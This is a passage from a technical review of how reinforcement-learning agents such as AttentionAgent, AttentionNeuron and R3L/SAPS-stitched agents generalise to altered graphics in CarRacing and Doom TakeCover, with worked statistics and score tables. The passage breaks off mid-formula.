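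The controller learned its weights for this code in a room whose walls and floor always looked the same. When the floor changes, the code changes, and so does the weighted sum that determines the action. The player may then step left when it should stand still, even though every fireball is where it would have been in the original room. The predictor also receives the altered codes and passes its internal state to the controller, so the error affects the action through the predictor too.

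The genetic algorithm and PPO adjust the image-processing layers to raise the game score. Tang and colleagues suggest that this end-to-end training may make those layers give more weight to the regions that matter. The genetic algorithm tests this idea better than PPO does, because its agent has the same architecture as World Models and differs mainly in how it learned. It scored 675 with the bars and 833 with the blob, while World Models scored 166 and 446.

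On the recoloured tracks the order reverses. World Models averaged 655 and the genetic algorithm 442, a difference of about four standard errors. An encoder trained only to rebuild images apparently coped with new colours better than one trained to win, and Tang and colleagues' explanation for the other changes does not cover this result. End-to-end training may encourage overfitting to colour, as with the invented agent that steered by the green of the grass. The difference may also be due to luck in training, since the table includes only one agent for each method.

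The experiment also can't show that attention protects AttentionAgent from these changes. AttentionAgent differs from World Models in other ways too. It has far fewer weights, it discards the image's contents after choosing the patches, and its image processing and controller evolved together. Any of these might account for part of the difference in results. A more informative experiment would change one of them at a time, for instance by passing the colours of the ten patches to the controller as well as their positions.

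### A worked example: how certain is the drop with higher walls?

AttentionAgent's largest loss came from the higher walls, where its average fell from 1125 ± 589 to 934 ± 560. The generalisation gap is 191 steps. With 100 episodes each, the two averages have standard errors of 58.9 and 56.0, a tenth of their standard deviations. For the difference between two independent averages, the standard errors combine as

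√(58.9² + 56.0²) ≈ 81.

The gap is therefore about 2.35 standard errors. If the walls made no difference to this agent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about 2% of such experiments. With three altered rooms, however, the probability of at least one such gap by chance is closer to 6%.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 32 to 350 steps. AttentionAgent probably does worse with higher walls, but its true loss could be as small as 3% of its original score or as large as 31%. The same calculation for all six changes gives:

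| Change | Drop in AttentionAgent's average | Standard error | Drop in standard errors | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 48 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 26 to 70 |
| Vertical bars | 14 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 7 to 21 |
| Red blob | 16 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 5 to 27 |
| Higher walls | 191 | 81 | 2.35 | 32 to 350 |
| New floor texture | 5 | 85 | 0.1 | −162 to 172 |
| Hovering text | 90 | 86 | 1.0 | −79 to 259 |

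AttentionAgent's 14-point drop with the vertical bars in CarRacing is better established than its 191-step drop with higher walls in TakeCover, because its CarRacing scores vary little from track to track. The TakeCover averages of 1125 and 1120 steps with the two floors are compatible with a true loss of 150 steps, so they don't prove that the floor has no effect. Tang and colleagues would have needed nearly 1,200 episodes in each room to bring the standard error of such a comparison down to 25 steps.

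World Models, however, fell from 959 to 243 steps, a drop of more than 12 standard errors, so running the test again would hardly change the conclusion about that agent.

These calculations account only for chance variation between episodes for one trained AttentionAgent, not for variation between training runs. An agent trained with a new seed might learn to choose patches along the top of the wall, which the change moves, or might ignore the walls. To measure that variation, researchers would have to train several agents, test each in the original and altered rooms, and calculate how much the gap between the two scores varies across agents.

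Testing the same agent on more levels doesn't fill this gap either. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares how often the released AttentionAgent and World Models agents fail on randomly generated CarRacing tracks. It represents the random choices that generate a track as 24 parameters and searches for values that produce failures. This can find rare failures that would not appear in 100 ordinary episodes, but the paper tests only one set of trained weights for each method and doesn't change the graphics.

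### Changes that suit the method

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that favour attention-based methods. They did not alter the properties of the objects that matter, and they write that their agent might handle such alterations as badly as agents without sparse attention, or worse.

Most of the six changes affect parts of the image that a player can ignore. An agent that discards most of the image has an advantage when the changes are in the part it discards. A harder test would recolour the fireballs, or replace the red and white markers at the bends with yellow and black ones, because AttentionAgent gives these patches the most votes and bases those votes on pixel values. These changes would also satisfy the design rule, since a blue fireball is as visible and deadly as an orange one.

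The colour change comes closest to this kind of test because it alters the road as well as the grass. It caused AttentionAgent's largest drop in CarRacing, though the most useful markers kept their original colours. The blob is a harder test than it may look, because its red is close to that of the markers and could have drawn votes away from the road. AttentionAgent's score of 898 suggests that this seldom did much harm.

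*Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) attributes the agent's generalisation to its ability to "not see details" that could confuse it. It compares the altered tracks to driving at night, in rain, in a different car, or with bird droppings on the windscreen, all of which a human driver who learned on a sunny day can handle. The bars and the blob resemble dirt on a windscreen, and the darker colours are a little like dusk. But rain and a different car would also change how the car responds to the controls, which none of the six tests does.

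### The proto-object agent

Pinto and Tavares (2025) later simplified the design further in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* by replacing the square patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. A stretch of grass can then count as one region, whereas AttentionAgent would divide it into dozens of overlapping squares.

Their agent first mixes the colour channels of each pixel with a few learned weights and adds the result to the original image. It then reduces each channel to one bit, leaving at most eight colours, and groups adjoining pixels of the same colour into regions. A typical frame has about 13 regions in CarRacing and 11 in TakeCover, compared with AttentionAgent's 529 patches. Eleven numbers describe each region, including its colour, area, centre and proportions. An attention step like AttentionAgent's ranks the regions, and the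 controller receives only the centre of the top-ranked region, which is two numbers per step compared with 20 for AttentionAgent's controller. The whole agent has 1,406 weights, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent.

Pinto and Tavares lacked the hardware to repeat the original training in full. When they retrained the patch-based agent alongside their own, they halved the number of generations (from 2000 to 1000), the population (from 256 to 128) and the episodes per candidate (from 16 to 8). These cuts left an eighth of the original training episodes for CarRacing. The cut for TakeCover was smaller, because Tang and colleagues report using only 5 episodes per candidate for that game.

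Pinto and Tavares tested the best agents over 400 episodes. Their ± figures are 95% confidence intervals for the average, so they are not comparable with the standard deviations in the earlier tables.

| Agent | Weights | CarRacing | TakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based agent, retrained | 3,667 | 888.69 ± 5.84 | 959.27 ± 58.85 |
| Proto-objects, one region | 1,406 | 910.39 ± 1.28 | 930.68 ± 57.19 |
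| Proto-objects, ten regions | 2,671 | – | 1192.82 ± 75.26 |

The proto-object agent with a single region beat the retrained patch-based agent in CarRacing and roughly matched it in TakeCover. The version with ten regions also used a larger attention module and a wider image filter, so the extra regions may not account for all of its improvement.

The retrained patch-based agent averaged 959 steps in the ordinary room, close to the 934 that the original AttentionAgent achieved with higher walls. Retraining the same design on a smaller budget lowered the score by nearly as much as raising the walls did. Pinto and Tavares's experiment can't separate the effect of the budget from chance variation between training runs, but either way, retraining can produce a difference of 150 to 200 steps in TakeCover.

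Pinto and Tavares also noticed that the one-region version of their agent ignores the fireballs in Doom. It follows the rightmost monster on the screen and moves from side to side in a steady rhythm. The monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving has usually left that spot by the time the fireball arrives. This strategy scored about the same as the patch-based agent, which does select patches with fireballs. They therefore suggest that the patch-based agent's controller may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and make little use of the fireballs' positions.

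If they are right, the three TakeCover tests are weaker evidence of robust vision than they seem. A player who steps back and forth without using the image would score the same with a new floor or hovering text. Tang and colleagues observed that their agent detects the wall near a corner and changes how it dodges, which is some evidence against such a blind strategy. Researchers could settle this by feeding the controller fireball positions recorded in another episode. If the score stayed near 1100, the agent would not be using the fireball positions.

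Pinto and Tavares tested their agent only on the original versions of the two games, although Tang and Ha had released the modified tracks in 2020 as a test suite, CarRacingExtension. There is therefore no evidence that an agent with fewer weights and larger visual units generalises better, or even as well. Reducing each colour channel to one bit could help, because small changes of shade would often disappear, but it could also erase the border of the road. In the original game, the road has a brightness of 0.4 in every channel, while the grass has 0.4 in red and blue and 0.8 in green. With a cut-off of 0.5, the road becomes black and the grass pure green. If the colour change adds more than 0.1 to both, all their channels exceed 0.5, so the road and most of the grass turn white and merge. This would happen in one episode out of 16 on average, unless the learned mixing of the channels prevented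 it.

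## Replaced backgrounds, noise and a second lane in CarRacing

The six changes in the previous section left most of the picture as it was. Tang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent on three larger changes to CarRacing, and it failed on all three. One replaced the grass with a video, another replaced it with random noise, and the third added a second road beside the real one.

### Video and noise

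Tang's code for these tests draws the new background first and the road on top of it. The grey surface, its borders and the red and white markers stay visible, so the change removes nothing a driver needs. The background is fixed to the ground, so it slides and turns beneath the car as the grass did. When the background is a video, it advances by one frame per step. For the noise background, the code generates a new random value for every colour channel of every background pixel at each step, so no pattern in the background lasts longer than one frame.

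In a 2020 post about the agent, Tang and Ha show it on two such videos, one of a cat and one of an arcade game. In the first, the selected patches settled on the cat's white belly and the car stopped. Neither the post nor the paper gives a score for the videos.

On the noise background, AttentionAgent scored −58 ± 12. If the episodes ran the full 1000 steps, which carries a 100-point penalty, the car earned 42 points from tiles, or about 4% of the track. The small standard deviation means the agent did about equally badly on every track.

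All the selected patches landed on noise, not the road. This may be because AttentionAgent selects patches by votes based on weighted sums of pixel values. Patches of plain grass look almost alike, so borders and markers stood out during training. Among hundreds of noise patches, a few will by chance have pixel values that attract more votes than any border does, and those few will change at each step. The controller then receives ten positions that jump around the screen.

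Tang and colleagues then trained agents from scratch on the noise background, with different numbers of selected patches. The last column assumes full-length episodes.

| Patches selected | Score in noise | Share of the track covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% |

These agents also selected only noise, yet they got most of the way round the track. Tang and Ha think the agents estimated where the road was by how many selected patches lay on each side of the screen. No patches land on the road, so if seven of ten lie on the left and three on the right, the road is probably right of centre. Twenty patches locate the road more precisely than five, which would explain why the score rises with the number of patches.

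The retrained agents' scores are not evidence that they generalise to noise, since they were trained on it. The scores show that this design can learn moderately well in noise. Because the agents find the road by the absence of noise, they might well fail on plain green grass, but Tang and colleagues do not report testing this.

### The second lane

For the third test, Tang and colleagues added an extra lane parallel to the real one and changed the blue channel of its colour. AttentionAgent's patches moved to the extra lane, and the car crossed over and drove along it. The researchers call this a limitation of the method and give neither a score nor a number of episodes. The six variants in Tang's code don't include the second lane, so anyone repeating the test has to build it.

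The second-lane failure differs from the other two because the agent could still drive. With the cat or the noise, it lost track of the road and the car went almost nowhere. With the second lane, it steered between the borders of a road, as it had learned to do, but followed the wrong road. The game gives points only for tiles on the real track, so a perfect lap of the fake one would presumably earn nothing.

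Training gave the agent no reason to prefer the real lane. Every training track had a single road, so the agent would have earned the same reward whether it stayed on the road where the car started or followed any road borders in view. Following borders is perhaps simpler for an agent whose controller receives only positions. A later section describes a similar result in the game CoinRun, where agents run past a coin that researchers have moved.

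The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. An agent that was better at ignoring irrelevant scenery would cope with the cat background, but a second road has the features that such an agent should keep. The agent would have to learn which road counts, for instance by training on some tracks where it loses points for following the wrong one. Tang and colleagues say that their agent generalises mostly because it attends to the right things, not because it reasons, and they point out that most human drivers keep off the opposite lane. Someone has to watch the car to tell which kind of failure occurred, because a car on the fake lane and a car parked in front of a cat can both end with a score near −100.

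### The AttentionNeuron layer

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, returned to changed backgrounds with an agent designed to keep driving after the screen was cut into squares and shuffled. People can learn to use one sense in place of another, for example by interpreting images from a grid of electrodes on the tongue, but this takes months. So that their agent could adapt without retraining, Tang and Ha added a new layer, AttentionNeuron, in front of AttentionAgent's voting step.

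The agent converts the last four frames to greyscale and divides them into 256 squares of 6 by 6 pixels, which do not overlap. Over four frames, each square holds 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 numbers. Each square goes to its own small module, a "sensory neuron". All the modules use the same weights, and none receives the position of its square. A module produces two lists of numbers:

- the value, which is simply the 144 pixel values;
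- the key, which consists of the 108 differences between consecutive frames and the three numbers of the previous action (steering, gas and brake).

The previous action is there to help identify the squares. When the car turns left, a square near the top of the screen changes differently from one beside the car, so the action and the change together give some information about where a square belongs.

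Write K for the table of all 256 keys and V for the table of all 256 values. Q is a fixed table of 1,024 rows, which stays the same whatever is on the screen. The layer computes

m = softmax( (Q W_q)(K W_k)ᵀ / √16 ) (V W_v),

where W_q, W_k and W_v are learned weights that turn each row of their table into 16 numbers. There are about 4,200 of these weights. The product inside the softmax gives every square a score for each of the 1,024 rows of Q, and the softmax turns the scores in a row into shares. Each row of the output m is then an average of the squares' values, weighted by these shares.

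A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose there were only three squares, with values 5, 1 and 3, and one row of Q gave them shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output for that row is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4. If the squares arrive in the order 3, 5, 1, their shares become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the sum is still 4. This works because Q is fixed. In AttentionAgent, the queries come from the image patches themselves, so shuffling the patches would shuffle the results too.

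The agent arranges the 1,024 output rows as a 32 by 32 grid of cells, then works like AttentionAgent, with cells in place of patches. Tang and Ha checked which square had the largest share in each row and found only 10 to 20 different squares at any step, mostly on the borders of the road.

An early version drove round the track but jittered from side to side. Tang and Ha suspect that this happened because the layer's keys rely on differences between consecutive frames. On a straight road, the frames are nearly identical and their differences carry little information, so constant steering may have given the layer more information. Tang and Ha stopped the jitter by blending each output with the previous one.

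Tang and Ha trained the agent with CMA-ES on the ordinary track with green grass. It scored 801 ± 147 there, 100 points less than AttentionAgent. They expected a lower score because the agent needs some time in each episode to identify its inputs.

Their own shuffling test makes this an unlikely explanation for the whole difference in CarRacing. When they reshuffled the squares every 25 steps, the agent still averaged 732. That is up to 39 reshuffles in a full episode for a total loss of 69 points, or less than 2 points each, so identifying the squares once at the start should not cost 100. The loss of colour or the difficulty of training the larger system might explain more of it. (Tolerance of reshuffling also depends on the game. In Atari Pong, where the agent had a perfect score of 21 without reshuffling, a new order every 25 steps brought it down to −20.)

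### Network randomisation

The rival method is network randomisation (NetRand), which Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It places an extra layer with random weights between the image and the agent, and redraws the weights repeatedly during training. Each draw changes the colours and textures in the image but mostly keeps the shapes, so a policy that depends on the outline of the road does well under more draws than one that depends on green grass. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the variation comes from the random layer and the game stays the same.

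NetRand alone did not learn CarRacing well, scoring only 480 on the training track. For a more useful comparison, Tang and Ha also put NetRand in front of AttentionAgent and trained the two together. This combination scored 885.

### Scores on four pictures

For the tests, Tang and Ha replaced the grass with one of four pictures, which they call KOF, Mt. Fuji, Ukiyoe (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and DS. They do not spell out KOF or DS. The agents had no further training. Each score is an average over 100 test drives, given with its standard deviation.

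| Agent | Green grass (training) | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

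AttentionAgent has the best training score but fails on all four pictures. A car that never moves ends close to −100, so these scores mean that the agent made almost no progress. Its score of −81 ± 4 on KOF is consistent with the car covering about 2% of the track and then stalling in nearly every episode.

An average below −100, such as the −107 on Ukiyoe, has to include runs in which the car left the playing field. The Farama Foundation documents a −100 penalty for this in the current game, and Tang's code from 2020 has the same penalty. In that code, the edge of the field is about eight road widths beyond the outermost part of the track, so a car has to drive some distance across the picture to reach it. A car that collects 30 points' worth of tiles and leaves the field after 400 steps scores 30 − 40 − 100 = −110. If it had stalled after those 30 points and stayed there until the end,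 it would have scored −70. AttentionAgent's score may therefore be lower on Ukiyoe (−107) than on Mt. Fuji (−57) only because the car kept moving on Ukiyoe, so the difference doesn't show that the agent found the road more easily on Mt. Fuji.

No method scores best on every background. The AttentionNeuron agent is far ahead on KOF, where every other agent scores 20 or less. On Mt. Fuji, the combination of NetRand and AttentionAgent leads by 206 points, more than 11 standard errors. The combination and the AttentionNeuron agent are level on Ukiyoe, where their scores differ by 5 points with a standard error of 19. NetRand alone scored 53 points more on Ukiyoe than in training, but still 128 fewer than the AttentionNeuron agent.

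The AttentionNeuron agent averages 495 over the four pictures and the NetRand combination averages 359, but this lead comes entirely from KOF. Without KOF, the averages are 445 and 496, so the ranking of the two methods depends on one of only four test pictures.

Tang and Ha describe their agent's losses on most of the pictures as mild. That is reasonable for Ukiyoe and KOF, where it lost 17% and 19% of its training score, but it lost 37% on Mt. Fuji and 79% on DS. Its score of 171 on DS was still the best of the four agents, although it corresponds to only about 27% of the track. Tang and Ha don't explain why DS is so hard. A picture differs from grass in colours, contrast, texture and edges all at once, whereas KAGE-Bench, covered in a later section, measures such background changes one at a time.

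### What might explain the improvement

Tang and Ha suspect that AttentionNeuron turns the image into a representation without irrelevant details, so the voting step no longer works on raw colours. This fits the scores, but their agent also differs from AttentionAgent in its input. AttentionAgent receives one colour frame at a time, while their agent receives four greyscale frames and computes the differences between them.

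Either difference could help without the new layer. Greyscale removes hue, so red and green areas of equal brightness look the same. The frame differences emphasise edges that move as the car drives, including the road's borders on any background. They also emphasise the outlines in a picture laid on the ground, which might be part of the trouble with DS. The comparison doesn't include an AttentionAgent trained on four greyscale frames, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the input alone.

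The four pictures are also a different test from the ones AttentionAgent failed in 2020, because they stay the same throughout an episode, while the video and the noise changed at every step. The new layer relies on differences between frames, so a background that changes by itself would fill the keys with irrelevant differences, and noise would do this to every background square. Tang and Ha do not report how the new agent does on the video, the noise or the second lane. Its design doesn't address the second lane, because a fake road's borders move across the screen just as a real road's do.

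### A later study with a much lower baseline

Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, trained the AttentionNeuron agent again as the baseline for a version meant to learn faster. Their version transforms the keys before the attention step:

K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|.

The squares and the absolute value let the attention scores depend on the keys in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows. On the ordinary CarRacing track, this nonlinear version averaged 827 ± 34. The baseline averaged 383 ± 184, less than half the score Tang and Ha had reported for the same design.

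The low score probably reflects shorter training rather than a failed replication. Muzaffar and colleagues measured both agents after 800 iterations, by which point their own version had stopped improving. Tang and Ha had trained for 4,000 generations, with 256 candidates each playing 16 episodes per generation, or about 16 million episodes.

| Agent | Iterations | Hardware | Training time | Score |
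|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Ha's original | 4,000 | 256 processors | about 10 days | 801 ± 147 |
| Baseline of Muzaffar and colleagues, measured early | 800 | one 12-core workstation | about 15 days, in proportion | 383 ± 184 |
| The same baseline, fully trained | 4,000 | the same workstation | 73 days | no average given |
| Nonlinear version | 700 to 800 | the same workstation | 25 days for 700 | 827 ± 34 |

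The score of 383 therefore comes from an agent that had completed a fifth of its training. Muzaffar and colleagues write that the baseline needed about 3,000 iterations to level off and that their version then matched it, which suggests that the design reaches a good score on their machine too. But they don't give a test average for the fully trained baseline, so this only weakly supports the original score of 801. They also don't state how many candidates and episodes made up an iteration. If they used fewer than Tang and Ha, even the two runs of 4,000 iterations involved different amounts of training.

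The gain in speed is also smaller when measured in time rather than iterations. By the reported times, one iteration took about 26 minutes for the baseline and 51 minutes for the nonlinear version. The baseline could have completed about 1,400 iterations in the 25 days the nonlinear version needed, and a comparison at that point would have been fairer to the baseline. The nonlinear version would also be difficult to reproduce from the paper, because Q has 1,024 rows in CarRacing and K has 256, and Muzaffar and colleagues don't explain how the formula combines them.

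Muzaffar and colleagues name generalisation to unfamiliar conditions as one aim of their CarRacing experiment, but they report no scores on the four replaced backgrounds (KOF, Mt. Fuji, Ukiyoe and DS). Checking the 2021 results would require testing several fully trained agents on all four. At 73 days per run, training five agents would occupy that workstation for a year.

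## New grass colours and camera views: recombining trained agents in CarRacing

The agents in the previous two sections faced the altered graphics after training only on the original track. Another approach keeps an agent's controller and replaces its encoder. Suppose one agent has learned to obey a speed limit on a track with green grass, and another has learned to drive on a track with red grass. Combining the first agent's controller with the second agent's encoder might produce an agent that obeys the limit on the track with red grass, without further training. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) built such agents for CarRacing in *Zero-Shot Stitching in Reinforcement Learning using Relative Representations*, using a method they call R3L.

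They trained every agent with PPO for 5 million steps, which took about three hours on one graphics card. Some agents drove on green, red or blue grass, and others had a distant view of the green track, with the camera's zoom at 1 instead of the usual 2.7. Three further groups saw the usual green grass but had a different task:

- In the slow task, driving faster than 35 costs 100 points. There is no time penalty and an episode lasts up to 3000 steps.
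- In the scrambled task, the five possible actions (left, right, accelerate, brake, do nothing) come in a different order.
- In the "no idle" task, the agent can't choose to do nothing.

Ricciardi and colleagues then split each network in two. The convolutional layers, which process the image, became the encoder, and the remaining layers became the controller.

### Why a direct join fails

Suppose an encoder describes each image with only two numbers. After training on green grass, it gives (1, 0) for a straight road and (0, 1) for a left bend, and its controller learns to steer left in proportion to the second number. Another encoder, trained on red grass, gives (0, 2) for the straight road and (−2, 0) for the left bend. It separates the two situations as well as the first encoder does, and its own controller drives equally well. But if the first controller receives the second encoder's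 output, the car turns hard left on the straight road and drives straight ahead at the bend.

Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the game favours one set of coordinates over another. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. The codes had different coordinates each time, but the distances between the codes stayed roughly the same.

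In CarRacing, joining one agent's encoder directly to another's controller gave average scores between −49 and 351, depending on the combination. Even when Ricciardi and colleagues joined encoders and controllers from separate training runs on the same green grass, the average was only 175, compared with 829 for the intact agents.

### Two ways to make encoders compatible

A relative representation describes an image by how similar its code is to the codes of a fixed set of images, the anchors. If x is the code of the current image and a₁ to a_d are the codes of the anchors, the controller receives

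z = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_d)], where cos(x, a) = x·a / (|x| |a|).

The cosine is 1 if two codes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The example above needs only a third anchor and an image to describe.

| Image | Code on green grass | Code on red grass |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1: straight road | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2: left bend | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Anchor 3: right bend | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.6, 1.2) |
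| Current image: gentle left bend | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.2, 1.6) |

On green grass every code has length 1, so the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. On red grass every code has length 2. The first similarity is (−1.2 × 0 + 1.6 × 2) / (2 × 2) = 0.8, and the other two are again 0.6 and 0. Both encoders therefore give the controller (0.8, 0.6, 0), so a controller that learned to steer from these three numbers can work with either encoder.

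The match is exact because the red codes are the green ones turned by 90 degrees and doubled in length, and rotation and scaling leave cosines unchanged. A shift, such as adding 5 to every number, would change them, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation common in neural networks to keep codes centred. Real encoders match only approximately.

Each encoder compares the current image with anchors in its own colours, so the anchors have to show the same situations in both versions of the game. R3L gets these matching images by recording the actions of a trained agent and replaying them on the same track with different grass. The game is deterministic, so the car passes the same places in the same order. If only the colours change, a program can also recolour the images directly.

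In reinforcement learning, the anchors' codes change whenever training changes the encoder, so the controller has to learn from inputs that keep shifting. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), describes R3L's remedy, which is to use a running average of the anchor codes. Each update keeps 99.9% of the average and adds 0.1% of the new codes, so the reference points drift gradually, over about 1000 updates.

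R3L requires every agent to train with relative representations from the start. A later method from the same group, SAPS, works on ordinary agents after training. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, use the paired anchors to fit a translation

x′ = R x + b,

where the matrix R and the shift b bring one encoder's codes as close as possible to the other's. In the example, R would turn the red codes back by 90 degrees and halve them, and b would be zero. The controller then receives codes in the coordinates it learned with.

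### Scores before and after joining

The intact agents provide the standard for comparison. Their scores are averages over four training runs and ten tracks.

| Intact agents | Green | Red | Blue | Far view | Slow | Scrambled | No idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 829 ± 54 | 854 ± 26 | 852 ± 48 | 872 ± 35 | 996 ± 6 | 879 ± 42 | 889 ± 19 |
| With relative representations | 832 ± 54 | 797 ± 86 | 811 ± 21 | 820 ± 22 | 624 ± 125 | 874 ± 20 | 862 ± 69 |

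Relative representations lowered scores by about 32 points on average across the three grass colours. They lowered scores by 372 points on the slow task, where scores can reach 1000 because there is no time penalty.

The next table gives the scores of the joined agents. Rows show the source of the encoder, which matches the graphics in the test, and columns show the source of the controller. Each R3L score averages 16 pairings of four encoders with four controllers, with each pairing tested on ten tracks. SAPS used five training runs.

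| Encoder | Method | Green | Red | Blue | Slow | Scrambled | No idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | R3L | 781 ± 108 | 787 ± 62 | 794 ± 61 | 268 ± 414 | 781 ± 126 | 824 ± 82 |
| Green | SAPS | 822 ± 62 | 786 ± 82 | 829 ± 49 | 764 ± 287 | 846 ± 66 | 781 ± 72 |
| Red | R3L | 810 ± 52 | 776 ± 92 | 803 ± 58 | 476 ± 430 | 790 ± 72 | 817 ± 69 |
| Red | SAPS | 859 ± 41 | 807 ± 52 | 809 ± 60 | 824 ± 192 | 838 ± 52 | 853 ± 50 |
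| Blue | R3L | 791 ± 64 | 793 ± 40 | 805 ± 48 | 564 ± 440 | 804 ± 41 | 828 ± 50 |
| Blue | SAPS | 839 ± 57 | 808 ± 70 | 814 ± 52 | 746 ± 319 | 832 ± 60 | 808 ± 62 |
| Far view | R3L | 527 ± 142 | 605 ± 118 | 592 ± 86 | 303 ± 100 | 594 ± 39 | 673 ± 91 |
| Far view | SAPS | 714 ± 45 | 712 ± 71 | 727 ± 52 | 762 ± 131 | 738 ± 44 | 626 ± 77 |

Maiorca reports almost the same R3L scores. His table lists 792 instead of 805 for the blue encoder with the blue controller, and 268 ± 14 instead of 268 ± 414 for the green encoder with the slow controller. The 14 is probably missing a digit, since the corresponding figures for red and blue are 430 and 440.

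Over the nine combinations of grass colours, R3L averages 793, only 20 points below its intact agents. Pairs whose encoder and controller trained on different colours did not score measurably lower than pairs trained on the same colour.

The far view was harder. With controllers from the three grass colours, R3L scored between 527 and 605 and SAPS between 712 and 727, compared with 820 for the intact far-view agent. The distant camera shows more of the track in less detail, so the two encoders may store different information about the same moment, and a change of coordinates can't restore information that one of them lacks.

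R3L's intact agents averaged only 624 on the slow task, so the method was already weak there before the join. The standard deviations above 400 suggest that some joined agents drove nearly the whole track while others failed. SAPS starts from ordinary controllers, which had scored 996, and keeps most of that performance.

The good results with scrambled actions are less surprising given that the controller had already learned the new order of actions on green grass, and that the order doesn't affect the information the controller needs about the road.

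Small errors also matter less in CarRacing, because a car that steers slightly wrong can correct itself a moment later. In Atari Pong, where the maximum score is 21, R3L's intact agents scored 20 or 21 and its joined agents scored between −7 and 8. SAPS's joined agents also did worse than intact ones in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, averaging between 8 and 52 under normal gravity, compared with about 200 for intact agents. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small mismatches between codes are enough to crash the spacecraft.

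### What "zero-shot" means for joined agents

The joined agents had no further training, so Ricciardi and colleagues call the transfer zero-shot. But the encoder for red grass had already trained for 5 million steps on red grass, with rewards. The experiments therefore test new combinations of a familiar appearance and a familiar task. They are not zero-shot tests of new colours under the stricter rule of Kirk and colleagues, which excludes data from the test environment. AttentionAgent, by contrast, had no images of the 2020 colour changes before its test.

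For the standard task, joining has no practical benefit, because the red encoder comes from an agent that already drives on red grass and usually scores at least as well as the joined one. Joining saves time when there are many tasks as well as many views. Maiorca estimates that training a separate agent for each of the 16 combinations of four views and four tasks would take 52 hours, compared with 13 hours for four agents that together cover every view and task. The published scores come from seven kinds of agent rather than four, which by the same figures take 22 hours to train, still less than half the time needed for all 16.

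Both methods also need the paired anchors. R3L's motivating example is a self-driving car that must cope with changing foliage, but nobody can exactly replay a drive on a real road, with the same traffic, in another season. Recolouring images avoids the replay but requires a known rule for turning one appearance into the other. Anyone with such a rule could turn red grass back to green and give the result to the original agent, without a new encoder. The published tables compare R3L and SAPS with direct joins, not with this simpler method.

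### Training on several colours

Maiorca's thesis tested one group of agents zero-shot on a new grass colour. These "multicolor" agents trained on grass that changed at random between green, red and yellow from one episode to the next. They averaged 839 ± 127 on green, 900 ± 32 on red and 158 ± 106 on blue, the new colour. A score of 158 corresponds to about 26% of the track if the episodes ran the full 1000 steps.

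Maiorca contrasts the score of 158 with scores above 800 for agents trained directly on blue grass, and concludes that exposure to variation does not produce the kind of generalisation R3L is meant to achieve. But R3L's blue encoder was trained on blue grass, so the contrast shows the value of data from the new colour more than the value of the method. He also doesn't report how an agent trained only on green grass scores on blue, so it is unclear whether the extra colours helped.

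Three grass colours may be too few for an agent to learn to drive when the grass is blue. The original grass differs from the road only in the green channel. If the other grass colours follow the same pattern, red grass differs in the red channel and yellow grass in both red and green. An agent could then drive with all three colours while ignoring the blue channel, but it could not find the edge of the road when the grass is blue. This is one possible explanation, and testing the agent with another mixture of red and green, such as orange, would help to check it.

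Maiorca also joined multicolour encoders directly to controllers from other agents, without relative representations, and the combined agents scored between −67 and 13. They would probably have failed however well the encoders handled colour, so these scores are not evidence against training on several colours.

Gymnasium, the library that now includes CarRacing, can vary the colours much more widely. Its `domain_randomize=True` option, which the Farama Foundation says was added in version 0.24.0, recolours the track and background at every reset.

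For an agent trained with this setting on, brown grass is just another draw from the training colours, so a small gap is no evidence that it can cope with colours outside that range. A stricter test would keep all shades of blue, for example, out of training and use only those for testing. The documented options provide no way to exclude particular colours, so this requires a change to the code. Testers can also change something the setting leaves alone, such as the camera or the texture of the ground. (The Doom tests in a later section randomise textures.)

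By default, each reset changes the colours along with the track, so a run of 100 episodes mixes 100 colour schemes. Resetting with `options={"randomize": False}` keeps the current colours, so a tester can average results over many tracks for each colour scheme.

### From 2D to 3D without images

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained a CarRacing policy whose only inputs are its past rewards and actions, so it cannot overfit to images. They then used it in a 3D version of the game with the same tracks and physics.

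CarRacing's own reward tells such a policy too little, because it arrives only when the car reaches a new tile. Byrd and colleagues replaced it with

r = e^(−d) × cos θ,

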